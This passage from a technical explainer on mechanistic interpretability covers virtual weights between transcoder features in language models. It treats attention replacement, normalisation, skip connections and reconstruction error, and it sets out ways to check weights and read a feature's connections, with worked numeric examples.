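and the OV weights act on this mixture. The weights themselves stay the same on every prompt, and everything that varies is in $m_q^{(h)}$. The attention weights $\alpha_{qk}^h$ come from the QK family by way of the softmax, a function that exponentiates a head's scores for all positions and divides by their total so that the weights sum to one.

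With a correction for the transcoder's errors, the six families reproduce the original model's output exactly. Residual-direct weights alone can mislead. For one feature, the inputs from token positions along the direct path nearly cancel those through attention. Even with all the weights, the heads aren't easy to interpret, and Turner, Wu and Batson think the four heads are probably polysemantic. In a model with several layers, chains of heads and chains of features would add many more families.

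### Replacing the attention layers

A head that does several unrelated jobs poses the same problem as a polysemantic neuron and has a similar remedy. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a sparse substitute for each attention layer, called Lorsa, in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replace the 12 heads in a layer, and 64 are active per token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 Lorsa heads replace 32, and 128 are active per token.

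The underlying problem is called attention superposition. One head can contain several units of attention, and one unit can be spread over several heads. For example, heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" also take part in completing acronyms. About 25% of the units that Lorsa learned were spread over more than one original head. For these units, an OV product through any single original head gives only part of the connection.

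Each Lorsa head reads one direction $w_v$ and writes one direction $w_o$, so its OV matrix has rank one. The fixed product through such a head therefore splits into two inner products:

$$e_t\cdot\big(W_{OV}\,d\big) = (w_v\cdot d)\,(w_o\cdot e_t),$$

where $d$ is the source's summed decoder vector. The head in the worked example already has this form, with $w_v = (0, 4, 0)$ and $w_o = (0, 0, 1)$. Both inner products are 2.0, which gives the same 4.0 as before. The first is an ordinary virtual weight from the source to the head and the second one from the head to the target, so an analyst can describe the head as a separate step. The attention weight still stands between the two, and the head contributes only if it is among the most active ones at that token.

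On the prompt "36+62=", Llama-3.1-8B's Lorsa heads carry each number to the last position in three pieces. For the first number, one head is active for values from 27 to 43, another for final digits 4 to 6, and a third for final digits 6 to 8, and only 36 satisfies all three conditions.

On automated interpretability tests, Lorsa heads scored higher than SAE features in 6 of 24 comparisons and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. He, Wang and colleagues conclude that the two are about equally interpretable.

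Lorsa simplifies what a head moves much more than where it attends. Reconstruction got worse when the query and key parts had fewer dimensions, so in each Lorsa head these parts have as many dimensions as in an original head (64 in Pythia-160M), and groups of Lorsa heads share these parts.

The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls Complete Replacement Models. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, users can generate circuit graphs from such a model for Qwen3-1.7B, in which attention heads and transcoder features are separate nodes. For each attention node, the site lists the features and pairs of features that contribute most to its attention from one position to another. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page gives April 2026 as the date of the underlying release, Llama Scope 2.

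Replacing attention as well as the MLPs adds another source of reconstruction error. Kamath and colleagues tried a different transcoder-like replacement for attention layers, and SAEs on the layers' outputs. In both cases, errors accumulated in the residual stream until they dominated the attributions.

### Why a head attends where it does

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) says that attribution graphs with frozen attention patterns leave attention routing unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has strong edges from "Sally" features on the earlier token to "say Sally" features and to the output. These edges are correct, but they explain only that the model repeats a word from the prompt, not why the heads attend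 to "Sally" rather than some other word.

Elhage and colleagues had already traced this kind of copying to induction heads in two-layer models, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could be seen as a step backwards here.

Frozen patterns also affect the size of an edge, because a source can change where a head attends. Suppose the source in the worked example raises the layer-5 head's attention from 0.25 to 0.9. Suppose also that everything else at that position would add 2.0 to the target at full attention, and that nothing at other positions matters. The edge is 13.8, but removing the source from the original model lowers the target's pre-activation by 15.1, because the head then passes on only 0.5 from everything else instead of 1.8.

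Kamath and colleagues explain attention by expanding a head's score for a pair of positions, before the softmax. Call the position that attends the query and the position it attends to the key. If the stream at each position is a sum of feature activations times decoder vectors, the score is

$$x_q^\top W_{QK}^h\,x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\,a_j\,\big(d_i^\top W_{QK}^h\,d_j\big) + \text{bias and error terms},$$

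where $i$ runs over the features at the query and $j$ over those at the key. The number in brackets is another kind of virtual weight. It connects two decoder vectors, and it takes effect only if both features are active. (In models with rotary position embeddings, the matrix also depends on the positions.) With 100 active features at each position, a single score has 10,000 such terms.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the expansion recovers both steps of induction. At the "Sally" token, features for first names interact with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." at the previous token, and the heads copy the information that this is an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", the heads attend preferentially to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the key side of the relevant heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and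 predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when the attention of all the other heads was frozen, so later heads probably compensate when earlier ones stop attending.

Sometimes the choice of head matters more than the features it connects. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features that lead to the answer receive strong inputs from the "banana" token, and the differences between these inputs don't explain why the answer changes. Kamath and colleagues found that one set of heads carries the inputs when the colour fits and another set carries them when it doesn't. Changing the colour features that these heads use to attend was enough to turn "Yes" into "No". An edge that adds up all heads doesn't show which set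 carried the inputs.

To credit an edge to particular heads, Kamath and colleagues had to rule out chains of heads. They put SAE features on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge joins adjacent layers and passes through at most one head. As a result, connections through an MLP are no longer linear, and they lose the input-invariance that transcoders were meant to provide.

The expansion also covers only the attention scores, not the attention pattern computed from them. Adding 3 to every position's score leaves the pattern unchanged, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores, so a large term in a score may have no effect. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores of competing positions, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. Error terms can also hide earlier steps. On a multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues traced the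 heads' attention to "correct answer" features on the right option, but couldn't fully determine how those features arose.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) takes a related approach, splitting a head's query space into interpretable parts. Because attention scores are linear in the query, the method also measures how much of each score these parts leave unexplained.

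*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) includes the softmax in its analysis. Its method, ACC++, doesn't need transcoders. For a head that attends from one token to another, ACC++ splits the output of every earlier head, MLP and embedding along the singular vectors of the head's QK matrix. It then removes the most influential pieces one at a time, recomputing the attention weight after each removal, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the signals that caused the head to attend to that token.

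Automatically written descriptions fitted 63% of these signals better than chance in GPT2-small, but only 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B. The signals also vary between prompts. Franco and colleagues found that, on sentences in which one person gives something to another, GPT2-small's heads receive different signals depending on the order of the two names.

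## Normalisation, skip connections and reconstruction error

Even on a path that bypasses attention, a source's contribution can differ from $a_s V_{st}$ for three reasons. Most models rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it. Some transcoders have a linear skip connection, which changes what passes through the layers between the source and the target. And no transcoder reproduces its MLP perfectly.

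### What we can fold into the encoder vector

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, write the layer normalisation described earlier as

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma + \beta.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $x$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned gain and bias, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. RMSNorm, a common alternative, doesn't subtract the mean, so its $\sigma$ is the root mean square of the entries.

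If the target's transcoder reads this normalised vector, its pre-activation is

$$h_t = \frac{\tilde e_t\cdot x}{\sigma} + e_t\cdot\beta + b_t, \qquad \tilde e_t = C(\gamma\odot e_t),$$

where $C$ subtracts from a vector the mean of its own entries. We can move $C$ from the stream to the encoder vector because the inner product is the same either way. The folded encoder $\tilde e_t$ depends only on trained weights, and it should replace $e_t$ in the virtual weight.

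Skipping this step can give a badly wrong answer. In the earlier example, $d_s = (2, -1, 0.5)$ and $e_t = (0.5, 1, 2)$. A gain of $(1, 2, 1)$ changes the encoder vector to $(0.5, 2, 2)$, and subtracting its mean leaves $(-1, 0.5, 0.5)$. The virtual weight is then −2.25 instead of 1.0. The three-dimensional example exaggerates the effect of subtracting the mean, which removes only one of 768 directions in GPT2-small, but the gain acts on every coordinate.

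Whether to fold the gain into the encoder depends on where the transcoder reads. The library TransformerLens can fold the gain into the model's MLP weights. A transcoder trained on the MLP's input then reads a vector without the gain, so folding it into the encoder as well would be a mistake. Other transcoders, such as those in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, read the stream before normalisation. Their virtual weights need no folding and have no denominator, but the transcoders have to approximate the normalisation as well as the MLP.

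### The denominator

The weight leaves out the division by $\sigma$ because $\sigma$ depends on the whole residual stream. Suppose $V_{st}$, computed with the folded encoder, is 1.0 and the source has an activation of 3. The source then contributes 1.5 to the target if $\sigma$ is 2, and 0.75 if $\sigma$ is 4. The table also includes a second source, which would contribute 1.0 without normalisation, and a total bias of −1.5.

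| Denominator | First source | Second source | Biases | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The first source contributes three times as much as the second in both rows, because all inputs to a target at one position share a denominator. We can therefore rank a target's inputs on one token without knowing $\sigma$, but we need $\sigma$ to compare contributions across prompts. Since the normalisation doesn't divide the biases, the same source activations can also make the target active on one prompt and leave it inactive on another.

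We also need the denominators to compare weights into different layers, because the residual stream grows with depth in many models. A simple correction is to multiply each weight by the average of $1/\sigma$ at the target's layer. Dividing by the average of $\sigma$ gives a different result. For denominators of 2 and 4, the first source's average contribution is $3 \times 0.375 = 1.125$, but dividing by the average denominator gives $3/3 = 1.0$. The corrected weight depends on the text used for the average.

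### Freezing the denominator, or removing it

When Ameisen and colleagues build attribution graphs, they hold each normalisation denominator at its value on the prompt. Hanna and colleagues do the same in *circuit-tracer*. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in diffusion models, takes the denominators from a single forward pass and combines biases and other constants into one number per target. In diffusion models, the gain and shift are constant only within a single diffusion step, so even the folded encoder changes from step to step.

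Freezing the denominator decomposes the pre-activation exactly on that prompt, but it doesn't predict what happens when we remove the source. Suppose the source contributes 3 to the target before division, the rest of the stream contributes 12, and removing the source lowers the denominator from 4 to 3. The target receives $(3+12)/4 = 3.75$ with the source and $12/3 = 4$ without it. The source's frozen contribution is 0.75, but removing the source raises the pre-activation by 0.25.

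Baroni and colleagues measured this discrepancy for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They first estimated each head's direct effect on the score of the correct next token with a frozen denominator. They then computed the true effect by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and recomputing the normalisation. The two values differed by an average of 49% of the size of the true effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). This figure doesn't transfer directly to pairs of features because it measures the effects of heads on output scores. A single feature usually writes less than a head and should change the denominator less.

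The same researchers also removed the denominators from GPT-2. They replaced $\sigma$ with a fixed average in one normalisation step at a time, fine-tuning after each replacement, because replacing all of them at once broke the model. After 300 to 800 training steps, the loss on a filtered version of the Pile, a large text collection, was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparison model's. The discrepancy for attention heads fell to zero.

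In such a model, the residual-direct term is the activation times a fixed weight, because the average folds into the encoder like the gain. But this requires training new transcoders on the model, and Baroni and colleagues advise caution in substituting the modified models for the originals. Removing normalisation also didn't significantly improve attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate of the effect of changing a component's activation. The remaining nonlinearities presumably cause most of that method's error.

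Elhage and colleagues suggested training models with batch normalisation instead, which uses fixed statistics after training and can therefore be folded completely into the model's weights. According to Baroni and colleagues, batch normalisation works less well than layer normalisation in language models. The one-layer model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* avoids the problem by having no normalisation. Its transcoder was trained on rescaled inputs, but the researchers estimated the rescaling constants from 100 million samples and folded them into the transcoder's weights afterwards.

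### Models that also normalise what a layer writes

Some models normalise a layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) notes that Gemma 3, for example, applies RMSNorm to the summed output of the attention heads. A head's contribution then depends on the outputs of the other heads in its layer, because RMSNorm divides them all by the same denominator.

If a model normalises its MLP outputs before adding them to the residual stream, the calculation depends on whether the transcoder learned to predict the output before or after normalisation. If it predicts the output after normalisation, its decoder vectors are already in the units of the residual stream and the calculation doesn't change. If it predicts the output before normalisation, we have to multiply each decoder vector by the output gain, and an extra denominator from the normalisation remains.

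With per-layer transcoders, this second denominator rescales all sources in the same layer equally. Sources in different layers have different output denominators, so their ratio can change from prompt to prompt. In a cross-layer transcoder, even the terms within a single weight can be rescaled differently, because each decoder vector has the denominator of the layer it writes to. The earlier example had contributions of 1.0, 1.5 and −1.5 from layers 2, 3 and 4, which add up to 1.0. With output denominators of 2, 3 and 1, they become 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5, which add up to −0.5. No single fixed weight can describe this connection, so it is better to store each layer's contribution separately.

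We can find out which output a transcoder predicts by running it on text and comparing its reconstruction with the MLP output before and after normalisation. A similar check on attention in *Circuit Condensation* shows that the head outputs add up to the model's attention output within a relative error of $6\times10^{-7}$. If we freeze every normalisation factor on a prompt, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* does for a Gemma 3 model, the output denominators become constants too.

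### Skip connections

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) adds a linear map from the transcoder's input to its output:

$$f(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest activations. The matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ starts at zero and learns the part of the MLP that a linear map can approximate, which leaves the rest to the features. In tests on Pythia-160M, the skip connection improved reconstruction without lowering the features' interpretability scores. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) uses skip transcoders for this reason and because plain transcoders sometimes reconstruct worse than sparse autoencoders.

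The skip connection changes the virtual weight between features that are more than one layer apart. Let $v$ be the part of the stream that comes from the source, just before the MLP of an intermediate layer $k$. An ordinary transcoder adds its features' decoder vectors and leaves $v$ as it was. A skip transcoder also adds $W_{\text{skip}}^{k}v$, so after layer $k$ the source's part of the stream is

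$$v + W_{\text{skip}}^{k}\,v = (I + W_{\text{skip}}^{k})\,v.$$

Applying this at every layer between the source's layer $m$ and the target's layer $l$ gives

$$V_{st}^{\text{skip}} = e_t\cdot\Big[(I+W_{\text{skip}}^{l-1})\cdots(I+W_{\text{skip}}^{m+1})\,d_s\Big].$$

The product omits the skip connections of layers $m$ and $l$ because layer $m$'s reads the residual stream before the source writes to it, and layer $l$'s writes after the target reads. For adjacent layers, the product is empty, so the weight is the usual $e_t\cdot d_s$.

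Suppose the example source is in layer 2 and the target in layer 4, and the only nonzero entry of $W_{\text{skip}}^{3}$ is a −0.5 that maps coordinate 1 to coordinate 3. This matrix maps $d_s = (2, -1, 0.5)$ to $(0, 0, -1)$, whose inner product with $e_t$ is −2. Adding this to the original weight of 1.0 gives −1.0. An analyst who looked only at $e_t\cdot d_s$ would get the sign wrong, and would see no intermediate step that could explain the difference because the skip route passes through no feature or attention head.

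Computing these weights for many features requires only a small change to the running sums described earlier, which is to multiply the running matrix $R$ by $I + W_{\text{skip}}^{l-1}$ before adding the decoder matrix for layer $l-1$. For a single target, working backwards and multiplying the encoder vector by the transpose of each factor takes less computation.

Without normalisation, $V_{st}^{\text{skip}}$ is still input-invariant. But if the skip connection reads a normalised stream, its contribution is divided by the normalisation denominator at its layer. In the example, denominators of 2 and 4 at layer 3 give weights of $1 - 1 = 0$ and $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, before division by the target's denominator. If two sources depend on the skip connection to different degrees, the ratio of their weights therefore varies with the input, even when they write at the same layer.

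Tools that compute edges from gradients have to treat the skip connection separately. Hanna and colleagues describe *circuit-tracer* as stopping gradients at the MLP outputs. If a program also stops the skip connection's gradient, the edge contains only $e_t\cdot d_s$, and the skip connection's output has to enter the graph as another node or as part of the error. If the gradient passes through $W_{\text{skip}}$, the edge includes the full product. A user can check which version a program uses by computing one edge by hand for two features at the first token, including any attention contribution, and comparing the result with the program's value.

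Reconstruction improves, but the MLP becomes harder to interpret because a dense matrix rather than the sparse features now represents part of its computation. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* leaves the analysis of that matrix to future work.

### What reconstruction error does to a weight

All these corrections concern the replacement model. The original MLP at layer $k$ outputs $y^{k} = \hat y^{k} + \varepsilon^{k}$, where $\hat y^{k}$ is the reconstruction and $\varepsilon^{k}$ is the error, so the target also receives $e_t\cdot\varepsilon^{k}$. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) adds this error to its graphs as a separate source node, with a different vector for every input. Error nodes have no inputs, so researchers can't trace a cause back past one.

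If we add $a_s d_s$ to the original model's residual stream, the direct effect on the target's pre-activation is $a_s V_{st}$, apart from the normalisation denominator, however poor the reconstruction is. We can't be sure whether the original MLP writes $a_s d_s$ when the feature is active. It may write more, less or something else, and the difference is in $\varepsilon^{k}$. Penalties on the sum of activations, like the one Dunefsky and colleagues use, cause a known bias. Zhuo and colleagues point out that such penalties shrink the activations that stay nonzero. If the penalty has reduced an activation from 3.5 to 3, the missing $0.5 d_s$ goes into the error term.

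The best-known error figures are from 2025. The table compares them with the November 2026 figure for Qwen3-8B-Base given earlier.

| Cross-layer transcoder | Total features | Active per token | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model (2025) | 10 million | 88 | about 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (2025) | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base (2026) | 1.2 million | 360 | 27.07% |

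The newest figure is the highest, but the models, training text and dictionary sizes all differ, so this doesn't show that the method got worse. Zhuo and colleagues define their error as a ratio of squared lengths, so an error of 27% means the error vector is about half as long as the MLP output's typical deviation from its mean ($\sqrt{0.27} \approx 0.52$).

The error also varies widely between layers. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer the same ten active features, the error was 5 to 12% in the first few layers, above 40% in layers 15 to 19, and below 4% in the last layer. Allocating the features more flexibly lowered the error in layers 15 to 19 by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Weights from source features in the middle of this model should therefore be trusted less than the average error suggests. The figures exclude tokens with extremely large activations, almost all of which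 are the first token of a sequence.

A low overall error can still distort the input to a particular target, because the error may point along that target's encoder vector. We can check this by computing $e_t\cdot\varepsilon^{k}$ on tokens where the source is active. If it correlates with $a_s$, the source's decoder vector has a component along $e_t$ that is systematically too small or too large.

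### Agreement between the replacement and the original

Small errors accumulate when the replacement model runs by itself. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model with their largest CLT, its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of the test prompts. They tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

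Attribution graphs give a less demanding measure. The completeness score is high when most of the input to the important nodes comes from features and embeddings rather than errors. The replacement score counts only influence that we can trace from the input tokens to the output. On a prompt ending "Examiner interviews are available via", the 10-million-feature CLT scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Per-layer transcoders with the same number of features scored 0.78 and 0.37. Zhuo and colleagues report that their method of training CLTs improves both scores compared with other methods.

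On unusual text, the features can fail almost completely. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled capitals and misspellings. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show where the refusal came from. Virtual weights don't help here because hardly any source features are active.

As in the XOR example, even a perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee mechanistic faithfulness, which is Ameisen and colleagues' term for the replacement working in the same way as the original. They measured it with the perturbation experiments mentioned earlier, adding the errors back as constants so that the two models matched exactly on the unchanged prompt.

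One layer after the perturbation, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. With a cosine of 0.8, the error can't fall below $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$ however we rescale one of the changes, so the sizes were roughly right and most of the error came from direction. Over further layers, the directions drifted apart gradually, while the sizes diverged drastically, especially for larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen denominators are the cause. In the original model, a perturbation that lengthens the residual stream vector also increases the next denominator, which limits the perturbation's effect, but in the replacement model the denominator stays fixed.

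In another test, Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time on 20 prompts and measured how much each later feature's activation changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influences in the graphs, which is good evidence that the graphs show which features affect each other in the original model. But the influences include indirect paths and attention, and the comparison uses absolute values, so the test doesn't check the sign or size of any single virtual weight.

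## Checking a weight and reading a feature's strongest connections

A comparison on one prompt will usually catch a mistake in a single weight, such as a decoder vector from the wrong layer, but tests of a whole replacement model won't.

### Checking the arithmetic on one prompt

To check a virtual weight $V_{st}$, you can choose a source, a target in a later layer and a token on which the source is active. You then run the model and record the source's activation $a_s$ and the normalisation denominator at the target's layer. Next, you compute the edge between the two features at that position as for an attribution graph, holding the MLP outputs, attention patterns and denominators constant, but you also hold the output of every attention layer constant. The gradient can then reach the source only along the residual stream so, up to rounding error, the edge should equal $a_s V_{st}$, or $a_s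 V_{st}$ divided by the denominator if the target's transcoder reads a normalised vector. The target can be inactive, because the comparison uses its pre-activation.

In the example with a source in layer 2 and a target in layer 5, the source has an activation of 3 and the virtual weight is 1.0, so both numbers should be 3.0. If they differ, you can often identify the mistake from the difference.

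| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| $a_s V_{st}$ is 13.5 | The sum includes the decoder vector for layer 5 |
| $a_s V_{st}$ is 0.0 | The sum omits the decoder vector for layer 2 |
| The edge is 6.0 | Gradients still pass through an attention head |
| The two numbers have the same ratio for every source of one target | One of them lacks the denominator |
| The ratio changes from source to source | Someone forgot to fold in the gain, left the decoders in rescaled units or ignored a skip connection |

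Checking a dozen pairs from different layers is safer than checking one, because two errors can cancel for a single pair. A stricter check adds up all the inputs to one target. With attention paths restored, the edges from features, embeddings and error nodes, plus any biases, should sum to the target's pre-activation.

Attributions from Dunefsky and colleagues' method may agree only approximately, because the method estimates the normalisation factor by comparing the vector's length before and after normalisation instead of using the exact denominator.

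If the two numbers agree, the code computes the intended quantity. Their agreement isn't evidence about the original model, because both come from the same encoder and decoder vectors.

### Why steering the source tests so little

A further check is to change the source's activation in the original model and see whether the target responds, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that this experiment is almost certain to succeed. Writing the source's decoder vectors into the residual stream has the expected direct effect on the target however poor the reconstruction is. The result is guaranteed if attention patterns are frozen and the intervention covers every layer up to the target's.

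Suppose we lower the example source's activation from 3 to 0 and hold MLPs 2, 3 and 4 to the outputs the CLT predicts for this change. If we ignore attention and normalisation, the target's pre-activation falls by exactly 3.0.

The informative test is one step further downstream, where the prediction can fail. Suppose the target has a virtual weight of 0.5 to a third feature in layer 7. If the target stays active, the third feature's input through the target should fall by $3.0 \times 0.5 = 1.5$. This holds only if the original MLPs in layers 5 and 6 respond to the altered stream as the transcoder features do.

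We also have to subtract the part of the change that is still forced. If the decoder vectors we removed have a combined inner product of 0.2 with the third feature's encoder vector, that feature loses 0.6 regardless of what the target does. A total drop of 0.6 would therefore be no evidence for the path through the target, while a drop of about 2.1 would support it. (This ignores the source's decoder vectors for layers 5 and 6, which add a further prediction about the same MLPs.)

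### Constrained patching

A cross-layer feature writes at many layers, which makes even the intervention hard to define. Adding each decoder vector to the stream during an ordinary forward pass can count an effect twice. In the example, the decoder vectors for layers 2 and 3 contribute 1.0 and 1.5 per unit of activation. Suppose that in the original model, MLP 3 produces its 1.5 because of what MLP 2 wrote. If we inject the layer-2 vector, MLP 3 adds 1.5 by itself. If we also inject the layer-3 vector, the total is 4.0 instead of 2.5.

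Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a procedure they call constrained patching:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a range of layers. For each layer in it, take the change in the source's activation, multiply it by the decoder vector for that layer, and add the result to the recorded MLP output.
3. Run the model again with the recorded attention patterns, holding the MLPs in the range to these outputs.
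4. Let all later MLPs compute their outputs normally.

MLPs in the range can't respond to the intervention, so no effect is counted twice. But this also blocks real responses within the range, so the result depends on where the range ends. In the earlier "DAG" example, the features for "Analytics" act mainly through features in layers 13 and above that promote parts of the acronym. The effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features should therefore level off as the range approaches layer 13 and shrink as it extends further, because the intervention then holds fixed the MLPs that would have passed the effect on. If the range included every later layer, the experiment would not test how the model responds.

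Iterative patching instead recomputes the features inside the range so that they can respond. This captures more of the effect, but repeated encoding and decoding of features makes errors accumulate. Ameisen and colleagues consider it less suitable for checking individual edges.

Their published steering experiments are better evidence for the direction of a virtual weight's effect than for its size. They usually perturb groups of related features, try several ranges and report the one with the largest effect. To change the model's output, they often have to set features to negative multiples of their original activations instead of zero, and they suspect this is because the experiments capture only part of each mechanism. For instance, reversing the sign of the single feature that promotes an A in the second place had little effect on "DAG", while multiplying its activation by −5 had a clear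 effect. A result that depends on a factor of −5 doesn't confirm the size of a virtual weight.

### Identifying a feature from its connections

Once the arithmetic is right, an analyst can sort all the weights feeding into a target feature and look at the largest. If the list is meaningful, the analyst should be able to work out what an unknown feature does from its connections. Dunefsky and colleagues tested this in nine blind case studies of features in layer 8 (counting from 0) of GPT2-small. They weren't allowed to see the text of any prompt, but they could use activations and attributions on numbered prompts and anything computed from the weights.

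In the best-known case, feature 355 had an activation of 11.91 on token 37 of one prompt. Attributions led to several earlier features, and virtual weights helped to identify them. One, a layer-6 feature on the same token, had its largest weights from two layer-0 features whose encoder vectors respond most strongly to semicolons. Another layer-6 feature, two tokens earlier, had its largest weights from a feature for Eastern European surnames and one for English surnames such as "Burnett" and "Hawkins". Other contributions came from a feature for years and one for opening parentheses. Dunefsky and colleagues guessed that feature 355 responds to semicolons in academic citations. They then looked at the text and found that the prompt contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)" and that the other top examples also fitted their guess.

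The weights showed what kind of text activates the feature but not how strongly. On "(Leisman, 1976;", its activation was 12.5 in the original model but only 4.9 when transcoders replaced all the earlier MLPs. More than half of the activation therefore depended on something the transcoders missed.

Dunefsky and colleagues count five of the nine studies as successes, two as mostly successful and two as failures. They graded their own guesses, and one success was the correct prediction that a feature would be largely uninterpretable. But in seven of the studies they followed a stricter rule, under which they couldn't check which layer-0 features were active on a prompt, since those features nearly reveal its words.

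Reading the weights led to a wrong prediction for feature 235. Its main contributor was a layer-7 feature with large weights from layer-0 features for "caught", "captured" and "catch", so the researchers expected it to respond to past-tense synonyms of "to catch". Its top examples contained only "caught", always as a participle. Feature 235's activation was 20.0 on "He was caught" and 0.8 on "He caught the ball". With transcoders in place of the earlier MLPs, the activations were 16.5 and 9.0, so the replacement had lost most of the distinction. A large weight from a "captured" feature didn't mean that the word "captured" would activate feature 235.

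In one of the failures, feature 479 received most of its input through attention heads. The researchers guessed that it responds to phrases like "with a total estimated". Some of its strongest examples matched, but many weaker ones were quite different, and it turned out to be a feature of the local context. In the other failure, the researchers guessed that the feature responds to "biology" as a subject of study, but it also responds to chemistry, psychology and economics.

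### Two-digit addition

A list of connections is easier to read when it contains only relevant features, as the addition study by Ameisen and colleagues shows. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with numbers from 0 to 99, and kept only the features active on at least 10 of them. A similar selection for the 18-layer model left 2,931 features. They then looked at the virtual weights among the remaining features.

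On this set of prompts, a plot of a feature's activation for every pair of numbers describes the feature completely, so nobody has to guess its meaning from examples. The researchers had made mistakes when they relied on ordinary text. They thought one feature meant "the sum ends in 5" because of the digits that followed it, but it detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9.

Most of the connections made sense in terms of these plots. Features for a particular number or final digit feed lookup-table features, which respond to combinations such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. The lookup-table features then feed features for properties of the sum. For example, a feature that promotes numbers ending in 5 has inputs from the lookup-table features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. The intermediate step is needed because pre-activations are linear, as explained earlier.

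Steering provided evidence of downstream effects, which a direct test can't. On "36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for a first number ending in 6. This suppressed the later features for the last digit of the sum but left the features for its approximate size mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. This pattern shouldn't be taken too literally, since suppressing the 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

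Addition is an unusually favourable case because the prompts all have the same form and attention heads bring the numbers to the "=" token, so the remaining steps can take place at that one position. Ameisen and colleagues also mention a success with less regular text. A general feature for harmful requests in Haiku has large inputs from features for specific kinds of harm.

### A list that makes little sense

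Without such a restriction, the lists are often disappointing. Ameisen and colleagues sorted all the virtual weights of the 18-layer model's "Say a game name" feature by size. The features with large weights included "Ultimate frisbee" and another feature for saying the name of a game, but many others were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games.

They attribute such a list to interference weights, so it doesn't mean that the arithmetic is wrong or that the features are bad. All the features share one residual stream, so nearly every earlier feature has some weight to every later one, including features that never occur in the same text. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding these weights was their main reason for studying attribution graphs. A graph for one prompt normally contains only the features active on that prompt,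 so most of the irrelevant pairs never appear.

### Why unrelated features can have large weights

Interference arises because the rank of the weight matrix can't exceed the number of dimensions of the residual stream, so training can't set each weight independently. Adjusting an encoder vector to strengthen one connection also changes the target feature's weights from all other sources.

Suppose that each of five targets should respond to its own source and ignore the other four. The ideal weight matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its rank is five. A two-dimensional stream limits the rank to two, which makes this matrix impossible. A good compromise is to space five directions evenly around a circle and have each source write the direction its target reads. Each target then has a weight of 1.0 from its own source, 0.31 from two of the others and −0.81 from the remaining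 two. Sparsity keeps these unwanted weights from doing much harm, as it does in the small networks that store five features in two dimensions. But the −0.81 weights will still appear near the top if an analyst sorts by absolute size.

We can also calculate how much interference to expect in larger models. Let there be $n$ sources and $n$ targets in a stream of $d$ dimensions, with all the intended weights equal to 1. For a matrix of rank at most $d$, the squared sum of the diagonal entries is at most $d$ times the sum of all squared entries. The sum of squares is therefore at least $n^2/d$, and the diagonal accounts for only $n$ of it. Dividing the rest among the $n(n-1)$ unwanted weights gives

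$$\text{average squared unwanted weight} \;\geq\; \frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}.$$

For $n = 5$ and $d = 2$ this is 0.375, which the circle matches exactly. For the Llama 3.2 1B transcoder of Draye and colleagues, with 65,536 features per layer and 2,048 dimensions, it gives a typical unwanted weight of about 0.022.

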